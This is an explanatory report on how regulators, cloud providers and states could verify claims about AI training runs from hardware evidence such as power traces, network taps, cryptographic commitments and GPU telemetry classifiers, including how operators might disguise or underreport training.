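# Verifying workload type and training-run properties from hardware evidence

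## What would a verifier need to know, and what evidence could it use?

AI workload verification means checking claims about what a set of computer chips has been doing. The operator runs the chips and makes the claims, and the verifier tests them without taking the operator's word. Researchers take their aims largely from arms control and their tools from computer security, and most of their methods are still proposals or small experiments.

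An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is computation that changes the weights. In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure how far the outputs are from their targets, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and make those changes, which is called the optimizer update. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times. Inference is running the model with fixed weights to produce outputs, as when a chatbot replies to a user. Training and inference load the hardware differently, and much of the field relies on that difference.

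Both run on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that carry out many multiplications and additions in parallel. A cluster is a group of accelerators on a fast network that can share one job. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes large training runs as using tens of thousands of accelerators and typically lasting two to six months. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a chip with that peak does useful work at 40 per cent of it, it performs roughly 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Ten thousand such chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^26 in nine or ten months.

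### Three questions and a harder claim

A verifier would need to know what type of work ran on the chips (training, inference, or something other than AI), how much of it ran, and whether the operator's declaration matches the work that took place. The declaration is the operator's statement of what ran, on which chips and when.

Answering one of these questions tells a verifier little about the others. An electricity meter can help set an upper limit on how much computation took place in a building, but not identify its type. A verifier that repeats a declared calculation and gets the same result knows that the calculation is genuine, but the operator may have needed only a tenth of its chips for it, leaving the rest free for other work.

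That last possibility leads to a fourth claim, that nothing else ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework around the distinction between declared and undeclared uses of chips. It divides undeclared uses into unexplained work in data centres the verifier knows about and work in data centres unknown to the verifier. Hardware evidence bears mainly on the known sites. Finding the hidden ones depends on supply-chain tracking and intelligence services.

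The fourth claim, that no other run happened, is harder to verify because it is negative. It requires accounting for all the time on all the chips, whereas one good piece of evidence can confirm a declared run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a less demanding version, which they call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and the operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

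Over 90 days, the ten thousand chips above offer 21.6 million chip-hours, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier can account for 95 per cent of that, the remainder is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well short of a 10^25 run. If a third stays unexplained, that is just enough for one. Seven such clusters, each 95 per cent accounted for, would together leave enough unexplained compute for a 10^25 run if the operator can spread one run over several data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect techniques for doing so to improve.

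### Who would ask

Regulators have the most immediate use for the answers because several laws impose duties based on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company behind it must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Erben and colleagues point out that a company could escape them by underreporting the computation used in a run or by never declaring the run.

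In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second on networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and states have since passed their own laws. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first law of its kind, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

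New York and Illinois have copied the number. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of the state's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's is in force. Federal law could still change these rules. Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and in July *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would introduce its own audits and transparency reports.

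To apply the California and New York laws, a verifier would need to know the compute used over a model's whole history, because both states count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. That history may span several clusters and a couple of years, so even a perfect measurement of one cluster over one quarter would give only part of the total. Thresholds also differ by jurisdiction, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold but below all the American ones.

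For now, figures for training compute come from the companies themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK as of April 2026 and found no independent technical means of checking reported training compute in any of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, describes an approach that trusts companies' disclosures and gives government bodies powers to verify them. Illinois goes further and will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit covers compliance and internal controls, which sounds closer to a review of documents and procedures than to a measurement of chips. California's law does, however, require the state's Department of Technology to recommend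 by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, considering, among other things, whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

Cloud providers are the second group with reason to verify workloads, either for their own purposes or because a regulator wants them to. They rent accelerators to AI developers and already collect data on their customers' use for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could have them report both the type and the size of large workloads. The simplest sign of type is the amount of hardware a customer rents and for how long. A customer that holds tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network for months is probably training a large model. A provider can estimate size by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours of access and an assumed average utilisation. This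 gives only an upper bound on any training run, because the customer may have spent part of the time on other work. A determined customer could also split a run among several providers so that none sees all of it. The EU also has a jurisdiction problem, since about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

Verification would be hardest between states checking each other under an agreement. No such agreement on AI training exists. Scher and Thiergart ask how the governments of the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping to one, and they assume that a cheating party would have a state's resources. Satellites and spies can find large buildings and power lines but reveal much less about the computation inside, so Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see more promise in cooperative checks, in which the inspected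 state (their "Prover") helps to demonstrate its compliance. That state will also want to protect its models, its data and perhaps military secrets, so openness that reassures the verifier may make the state less secure. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation if an agreement took effect today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the hardware-based methods until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially.

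### Two kinds of untrusted operator

A data-centre provider checking on a tenant faces a much weaker opponent than some other verifiers do, because the tenant controls only software. The tenant can write code to confuse an observer, by adding useless calculations, slowing the work down or mixing training with inference. But it has no access to the provider's power meters or network switches, so the provider can normally be confident that the tenant has not altered them.

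An owner controls the whole machine. It can install modified firmware (the low-level software inside a device) so that the chips report false numbers. It can run an extra cable around a network tap, feed a rack from a second power supply, or keep chips in a room that no inspector has visited. It can also do everything a tenant can. The main reason owners are so much harder to check than tenants is that the verifier has to establish that a signal is real and covers all the hardware before it can judge whether the signal looks like training.

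Erben and colleagues warn that data from cloud providers may be less useful when the provider and the developer are closely integrated or part of the same company. Google, for example, sells cloud computing and trains its own models, so a regulator that used Google's data to check those models would be relying on the company it was inspecting.

A device probably can't be perfectly protected from its owner. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards. Under this standard, an operator may be able to interfere with a device, but not without leaving signs that an inspector will find. The difference between tenants and owners also matters when interpreting experimental results, because a detector that catches every disguise a tenant can devise in software may be worthless against an owner who can edit the detector's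 input.

### Four sources of evidence

Chip telemetry is the cheapest source of evidence because the instruments are already built in. An accelerator reports its own power draw, temperature, utilisation and memory in use, and Ansari notes that the H100 also counts operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. The verifier has to trust the chip, its firmware and the software that relays the readings. Ansari rates these counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

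Off-chip sensors are devices separate from the chips, such as current probes and power meters, that belong to the verifier. The verifier no longer needs to trust the chip, but it must trust that nobody has tampered with the sensors and that they measure all the power reaching the chips. Baker and colleagues see it as an advantage that engineers could add these sensors to existing hardware. In their scheme, the verifier uses the sensors mainly to estimate the total computation a site performed, which it can compare with the sum of the declared workloads.

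The network links between chips are a third source of evidence, since accelerators that share a job must exchange data constantly. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. The verifier must trust the tap and be sure that there is no other path between the chips. Taps can give far more detail than a power meter, and in some designs enough to check the traffic against the declared work, but they also expose far more of the operator's secrets. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to existing machines, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

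Execution records are signed or committed logs of what a chip or cluster computed, including snapshots of the weights at intervals, the order of the training data, and inputs and outputs. A log is only the operator's claim unless something ties it to the machine. The verifier must trust that link, which may be a signing key inside the chip that the operator cannot extract, or a separate computer on which the verifier can safely rerun part of the work.

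A verifier can also get evidence from people. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage make up half of the layers in Baker and colleagues' plan, and they need no new technology.

### Commitments

A log is useful only if the operator cannot rewrite it after learning what the verifier means to inspect. Cryptographic commitments prevent such rewriting without revealing the weights or the training data. Handing over the whole log as the work proceeds would also prevent it, but would reveal both.

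Commitments use a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, while changing even one bit gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given string. To commit to a file *x*, the operator picks a random number *r*, computes *c* = H(*r*, *x*), where H is the hash function, and sends *c* to the verifier. The random number prevents the verifier from identifying the file by hashing likely candidates. Later, the verifier can ask for *x* and *r*, perhaps inside a secure room from which nothing leaves, and compute the hash again. If the result equals *c*, this is the file the operator had when it made the commitment.

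One hash can also stand for many files. The operator hashes each file, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash is left. To prove that a particular file was among a million, the operator needs to show only that file and about 20 intermediate hashes, so the other files stay secret. This lets the verifier spot-check the files. If the operator has faked a fraction *f* of them and the verifier opens *k* at random, using a test that always detects a fake, the chance of finding no fakes is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1 per cent of the files faked and 300 opened, that chance is about 5 per cent. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring large training runs applies this idea to weight snapshots that chips save during training.

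The calculation depends heavily on that test. A commitment prevents the operator from changing its record later, but it does not show that the record is true. An operator can fabricate a log from the first day, commit to it, and later open it without a mismatch. To detect this, the verifier has to compare the log with something the operator did not write, such as a power trace, the traffic on a cable, or the result of rerunning the computation.

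## What physical traces does training leave that inference does not?

A power trace or a recording from a network cable can expose a false log only if training and inference affect the hardware differently. They do, because training runs the same calculation as inference on each input and then adds three more stages of work. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because Meta published unusually full details of the run. The model has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports training on up to 16,384 H100 chips.

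### One training step

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, or 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token for Llama. The chips fetch a weight from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed and memory traffic is comparatively light. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip doing this kind of work draws close to its rated maximum power. There is also some network traffic, because Meta had to split each copy of the model over 128 chips, which pass intermediate results to one another. A company serving a model this large to users also has to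 split it, so this traffic is not a sign of training.

The backward pass then works from the error back through the model's layers and calculates a gradient for every weight, which is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Each layer needs two multiplications as large as the one in the forward pass, one to get the gradients of its own weights and one to carry the error to the layer before. That makes 4 FLOP per weight per token, and 6 for both passes together. Six times 405 billion weights times 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the same total for the run. The figure of 6 is slightly low because it ignores attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with each other. An NVIDIA benchmark page gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens,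 or about 6.5 per weight per token. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, and power stays high throughout.

Next comes the gradient exchange. Meta ran 128 copies of the model side by side on different text, so each copy computed different gradients, and the copies had to average them before updating the weights. At 4 bytes per gradient, each copy contributed about 1.6 terabytes. This exchange is training's heaviest demand on the network between copies, and inference has no equivalent. Scher and Thiergart point out that separate groups of chips doing text inference need to exchange little more than tokens. The gradient exchange involves hardly any arithmetic, so power falls while it runs. Engineers overlap part of it with the backward pass, but according to Choukse and colleagues, most jobs still have a significant pause for synchronisation at the end of each step.

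The optimizer update comes last. For each weight, the chip performs perhaps a dozen operations on about 30 bytes of data. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory, so the update leaves its arithmetic units almost idle while using all of its memory bandwidth. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current flowing into a single H200 and found that training was most recognisable by its optimizer update, which is quieter than the other phases. They expect that the memory limit explains why it is quieter, but they did not measure this separately.

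For Llama, one step covered about 16.8 million tokens and required about 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Each chip sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second, so a step took roughly six seconds. The chips also pause every so often to save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which the run can restart after a failure. Power drops steeply during a checkpoint and may take tens of seconds to recover, according to the Uptime Institute (2026), a data-centre research firm.

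### Memory

Training also needs far more memory than inference. The table shows a typical arrangement with Adam, the most common optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight. The gradients are 32-bit, as in Meta's run.

| Held in memory | Bytes per weight | Total for 405 billion weights | Needed for inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 0.81 TB | Yes |
| Gradients (32-bit) | 4 | 1.62 TB | No |
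| Optimizer's precise copy of the weights | 4 | 1.62 TB | No |
| Optimizer's two running averages | 8 | 3.24 TB | No |
| All of the above | 18 | 7.29 TB | |

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fit on 11 chips, while the full training state needs at least 92. Training also has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, whereas inference can discard most of them immediately.

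The ninefold gap in memory use is much harder to see on any one chip. Meta divided the optimizer state among all 16,384 chips, about 0.3 gigabytes each. Inference can also fill memory with a cache of intermediate results for every token of every open conversation. For Llama 3.1 405B, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token. A hundred conversations of 128,000 tokens therefore use about as much memory as all the gradients and optimizer state, so measuring how much memory is in use cannot distinguish the cache from training data structures.

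Some training needs little of the extra memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so it stores few gradients and little optimizer state. It also takes less arithmetic, about 4 FLOP per weight per token, because the backward pass must still carry the error through the frozen layers but can skip computing gradients for their weights.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

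Inference has two phases that load a chip in opposite ways. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once. This is the same calculation as the forward pass in training, at the same 2 FLOP per weight per token. The chip again fetches each weight once for many tokens, and its power draw is high. A chip running only prefill would look much like one in the forward pass of a training step, but no backward pass, gradient exchange or optimizer update would follow.

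In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch all the weights again for each token. For a single user, Llama's chips would move 810 gigabytes per token to do 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP. That is one operation per byte, while an H100 could do about 300 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. Companies therefore serve many users in one batch, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. A batch of 50 users gives 50 operations per byte, and it takes around 300 users before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit.

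Power rises with batch size. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), ran a smaller Llama model with 70 billion weights and found that power rose with the number of prompts up to about 325, then levelled off at 2.8 kilowatts. The 325 prompts are close to the 300 from the simple calculation, but this may be partly luck, since available cache memory and the serving software's settings can also cap the batch.

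Inference can draw anything from modest power to nearly as much as training, depending on the number of users and the length of their prompts. The level of power is therefore a weak clue, and an observer can learn more from how it changes over time.

### Why a whole site rises and falls together

No chip in a training job can start the next step until it has the averaged gradients, and the average is not ready until the slowest chip has finished. All the chips therefore compute and pause together. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for steadier power supplies, reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 per cent almost instantly when it switches from computing to communicating. With a drop that large, a job on 50,000 chips might go from 35 megawatts to 7 and back in every step.

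The usual figure for this rhythm is about once a second, but it varies a lot. Choukse and colleagues report that the time between dips can range from about a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In the production trace they analysed, most of the power variation lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second in their simulations. Llama's six-second step is slower than either range, at about 0.16 cycles per second, although shorter pauses within a step can add faster fluctuations. The depth of the dip is also uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues use a drop of about 30 per cent, taken from Ko and Zhu's model of data-centre load in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), whereas *EasyRider* gives 80 per cent. Some of that difference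 is probably due to how much each job overlaps communication with computation.

Meta's engineers saw power fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts" across the data centre during the Llama run, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The passage gives three causes: chips waiting for a checkpoint, chips waiting for communication to finish, and the whole job starting or stopping. It therefore doesn't show that the once-a-second rhythm caused swings this large, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that rhythm. The size of the job also limits how much the rhythm could have contributed. At 700 watts each, 16,384 H100s draw about 11.5 megawatts, so an 80 per cent dip would be about 9. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* puts the full 24,000-chip cluster, including its other computing equipment, at about 30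 megawatts. The largest swings were more likely caused by the job starting or stopping than by the regular rhythm of training.

Power draw in batched serving fluctuates with each decode step, but irregularly. The software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work varies, and prompts arriving at random add short bursts of prefill. A site also usually serves a model from many unsynchronized copies, whose fluctuations mostly cancel. If 100 independent copies each fluctuate by 1 kilowatt, the total fluctuates by about 10 kilowatts (1 kilowatt times the square root of 100), whereas 100 groups of chips in one training job that each swing by 1 kilowatt do so together, for a total swing of 100 kilowatts.

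This also explains why the rhythm is nearly absent when a chip trains alone and has no others to exchange gradients with. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single busy A100, an older Nvidia chip, the training cycle changed the power draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4 per cent.

Kimpson and colleagues note that some inference can produce a cycle like that of training, because the servers repeat the same work in step. This can happen when a group of servers does only prefill under steady demand, or when a large batch of documents goes through a model overnight. The Uptime Institute's statement that inference "does not create similar electrical patterns" is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it seems right for chatbots serving the public. For ordinary serving, Kimpson and colleagues rely on a model that they have not checked against measured traces.

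The opposite error, missing a training run, may become more common because operators have their own reasons to smooth out training's power draw. Power swings at certain frequencies can damage generators and destabilise the grid, and the largest training sites now exceed a gigawatt. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports filling the dips in power at a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips by running dummy calculations that could draw nearly 800 watts per chip. The pulses disappeared from the site's power trace, and performance fell by less than 3 per cent. NVIDIA has built a minimum power level and limits on how fast power can change into the GB200. *EasyRider* would smooth power with batteries and filters in each rack.

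A steady power trace therefore does not rule out training, and it does not necessarily mean the operator is hiding something. If a battery smooths the trace, a verifier can recover the rhythm of training by measuring between the battery and the chips. Dummy calculations are a harder problem because they flatten the power draw of the chip itself, so moving the meter does not help.

### Does energy give training away?

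An operator that smooths out training's rhythm may still be unable to hide its total energy use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that energy is a fundamental constraint because the backward pass takes twice the computation of the forward pass, making training three times as energy-intensive as inference "for the same number of tokens processed". They write that an operator can change when it uses that energy, or train less, but cannot eliminate the energy without eliminating the update that makes the workload training.

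Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as reading prompts with it, but a power meter can't detect this difference because it doesn't record the number of tokens. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second can train Llama on about 165 tokens per second, or read prompts with the same model at about 495. The chip does the same amount of arithmetic per second in both cases and draws roughly the same power. An operator that secretly trained on a billion tokens could therefore claim to have read three billion tokens of prompts, and the electricity bill would be consistent with that claim.

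Even per token, the factor of three applies only to prefill or equally efficient inference. Decode in small batches can use more energy per token than training. With ten conversations in a batch, memory bandwidth limits each H100's share of the output to about 41 tokens per second, a quarter of the rate at which it could train. To use less energy per token than training, the chip would have to draw less than a quarter of its training power, which is barely above the 20 per cent that *EasyRider* gives for idling. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a benchmark of inference power, also found that energy per token depends heavily on how the operator configures the system.

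Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure data centres in which inference drew less power than training. This difference is useful against an operator who is not trying to hide, and they may well be right to include power in their classifier. But it reflects how companies happen to run inference, with memory-bound decode and uneven demand, and an operator can choose to run it differently.

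The argument would be stronger if the verifier could count tokens independently, for example from users' records or from the text entering and leaving the site. It could then check whether the site used too much energy for the tokens it served. It would still need to know how much energy that model should use per token on those chips, with those batch sizes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that even the energy of a single operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

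## Can a chip's own counters show that it is training?

Energy use alone cannot show that a chip is training, but it may when combined with the chip's other readings. Researchers usually test this by fitting a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings how to sort new ones.

Supercomputing centres tried this first, to check whether their users ran the programs they had promised to run. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) measured the current flowing into a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Their classifier recognised particular scientific programs with a precision (the share of its identifications that were correct) of up to 97 per cent. They wanted to detect abuses such as cryptocurrency mining, but did not consider users who deliberately disguise their work.

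*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released readings from seven sensors on each GPU (graphics processing unit) for 3,430 labelled jobs on an MIT cluster. Using 60 seconds of readings from the middle of a job, the paper's best classifier picked the right neural-network design out of 26 in 93 per cent of cases. Every labelled job was a training job, so the classifier only had to tell one kind of training from another. Rahman and Tajdari cite this work as evidence that a classifier can separate machine learning from other computing, but it didn't test that.

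### Nine readings, once a second

In experiments published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier can tell training from everything else. They recorded nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent to and received from the host (the computer that the GPU is plugged into). Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the work. Other researchers have used more detailed counters to identify which model a chip is serving, but collecting those adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time.

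The recordings cover 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 446 were ordinary training runs, 421 were training runs that the researchers had disguised, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering or idling. There are about 150 distinct workloads. The paper gives a total of 162, but its counts by category add up to 152 in one place and 149 in another. The runs took about 65 hours in total, so the average run lasted less than three minutes.

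For the main results, Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds, and described each window with 166 numerical features. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Fifteen detect repeating patterns by measuring how closely a counter's value resembles its value between 1 and 20 seconds earlier. Others record how fast memory use grows or how much of the time the chip is idle.

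A random forest then classifies the window as training or not. It consists of 400 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount. The average of the trees' answers serves as the probability of training.

Rahman and Tajdari tried a simpler rule, which sorted workloads by the amount of arithmetic they do per byte fetched from memory. It did not work, because 101 of 286 inference set-ups on an H100 fell within the range for training. Prefill was among the workloads most often mistaken for training, as one would expect from its similarity to a forward pass. Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted features, reached 89.8 per cent accuracy, about eight points below the random forest, so the combinations of features evidently matter.

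Reading the counters once a second accurately captures only cycles longer than two seconds. The six-second steps of Meta's Llama run would be visible, but a job with one step per second would appear distorted or not at all. The classifier therefore makes little direct use of the fast rhythm that distinguishes large training jobs, and presumably depends more on slower changes in memory, power and utilisation.

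### How accurate is it?

The classifier's headline accuracy is 98.2 per cent. It caught 98.9 per cent of training windows, and its false-alarm rate was 3.06 per cent, or about one in 33 windows of permitted work. These results must include disguised training, because they come from 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, although the paper presents them as results for undisguised work.

On undisguised work alone, the classifier made no errors when it had been trained on other runs from the same GPU models. The inference and non-AI runs were presumably the same in both tests, so the false alarms may be largely due to including disguised training. If some of the training workloads are built to resemble inference, the boundary between the two categories shifts, and some real inference is classified as training.

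A perfect score also says less than it seems to, because the test was fairly easy. With about nine runs per workload, the classifier had usually seen a near-copy of the run it was judging. When Rahman and Tajdari held back every run of one workload and tested on that, undisguised accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent. That is probably the better guide to how the method would do on an unfamiliar program. (Against the hardest unfamiliar disguises, it fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.)

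The classifier transferred well to new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time, fitted the classifier to the other eight, and tested it on the one left out. It scored 100 per cent on every model except the B200, where the score was 99.8 per cent in the table and 99.4 per cent in the text. Many of the workloads had also run on the other chips, so this tests how the classifier handles new hardware more than new workloads. Classifiers fitted to a single GPU model were much less reliable. Transfer between data-centre chips stayed above 90 per cent, but classifiers fitted to consumer chips often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre ones. A regulator would want recordings from a wide range of chips, which doesn't seem hard to arrange.

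New kinds of model may be a bigger problem than new chips. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used power readings from a single GPU and fitted a verifier only to training runs of Llama language models. The verifier classed training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, as similar. Training runs of BERT, an older type of language model, lay near the verifier's boundary, and those of an image-recognition network lay well outside it. The verifier had learned the pattern of one type of training, so it would have missed others.

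### Three per cent of ten thousand chips

Even with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common training is at the site. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, 62 per cent of the runs were training, so most alarms were bound to be correct. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, of which 9,900 are serving users and 100 are secretly training. In any one window, the classifier would flag 99 of the training chips and 303 of the others, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. If no chips at the site were training, the classifier would still produce about 37,000 false flags an hour, even without overlapping windows.

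Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, raises an alarm only when the detector flags three of five consecutive windows. If errors were independent between windows, the probability of this happening on a permitted chip would be about 10 × 0.0306³ × 0.9694², or 0.03 per cent, which leaves about three false alarms across the site.

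But errors within one run are correlated. Neighbouring windows share half their readings, and more importantly, a program that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next. The table shows the effect of this correlation for the 10,000-chip site.

| Alarm rule | Permitted chips flagged (of 9,900) | Training chips flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One window | 303 | 99 |
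| Three of five windows, all errors random | 3 | 100 |
| Three of five, half the errors persistent | about 150 | 99 or 100 |
| Three of five, all errors persistent | 303 | 99 |

Kimpson's experiments suggest that persistent errors are common, though he monitored a single GPU with a current probe rather than with the chip's counters. When he applied a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had fitted to their own recordings, which included disguised training, it flagged every window of prefill as training. Waiting for more windows would not have corrected the error. Another classifier, trained on data from the GPU it was monitoring, raised three alarms in about half an hour of permitted decode under the three-of-five rule. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 60,000 alarms an hour, although three alarms are too few to establish a rate.

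A real site's false-alarm rate could be much lower or much higher than 3 per cent. The published figure is an average over fewer than 60 permitted workloads, whereas a large site may run only a handful of programs, each on thousands of chips. There will be almost no false alarms if the classifier gets those programs right, but it will wrongly flag most of the site's chips if it misjudges the main one.

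The verifier can also raise the threshold, so that the classifier flags a window only at a higher probability. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this requires no refitting, and that a regulator and a cloud provider might well choose different settings. If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent but caught only 90 per cent of training windows, one window would give 10 false flags and 90 true ones. (These rates are invented, since the paper reports results at only one setting.) With the three-of-five rule and random errors, the verifier would still find 99 of the 100 training chips. When a run lasts for weeks, the verifier can miss some windows and still detect it.

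A false-alarm rate that low is hard to measure. The experiments included 537 runs of permitted work. Even if the classifier had judged every one correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 3/537, or about 0.56 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That would be about 55 of 9,900 chips. Even that limit is optimistic, because it treats repeated runs of the same workload as independent. A verifier would probably need to record a site's normal work for some time before it could confidently set a threshold there.

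### Eight chips are not a cluster

The largest machine Rahman and Tajdari used had eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters (weights). They tested no job spread over several machines, although frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips. They expect bigger runs to remain recognisable because the chips have to communicate so much. That seems plausible, but the network between machines differs from the links inside one, and nobody has published this kind of test at frontier scale.

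The experiments also did not include inference services that handle requests from many users at once, which is the work most inference chips at a large site do. They left out data processing and the kind of predictive analytics that companies run on GPUs. They also omitted the dummy calculations that some operators now run to steady their power draw, which would change several of the nine readings during training. All the chips came from Nvidia, so chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are untested.

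Someone with a large cluster could fill much of this gap by publishing labelled recordings. A 2026 forum post, *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss public cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs that researchers used to train the open model Apertus. The post argues that frontier companies probably won't share labels for their large runs, and that individual researchers have labels only for small ones. Recordings from Alps would at least show whether the accuracy holds on thousands of chips as well as on eight, though they would be of little use for judging accuracy when operators cheat.

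### Who is reading the meter?

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp regard this as the main weakness of on-chip counters, because the operator controls the software that reads them. An operator could train a model while sending the verifier readings recorded last week, when the chips were running a chatbot, and even a perfect classifier would label the workload as inference.

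The counters seem accurate when nobody interferes. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a meter at the wall socket. For undisguised work, each extra watt on the counter corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall.

A cloud provider checking its tenants is in a fairly good position, since it can read the counters through its own software. (If a tenant rents the whole machine and installs its own operating system, much of that advantage disappears.) Ansari accordingly rates workload classification as deployable today where the operator cooperates. For an owner who might cheat, Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only with three protections in place:

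- **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitoring program must get its values from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected area of the GPU's firmware. Otherwise the operator can simply return false numbers.
- **Signed telemetry.** A key built into the hardware must sign the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier. Each request also needs a fresh random number, which the signed reply must include, to stop the operator replaying old readings.
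- **Verified monitoring software.** The machine must prove that it is running the agreed program and classifier, and not a version that labels everything as inference.

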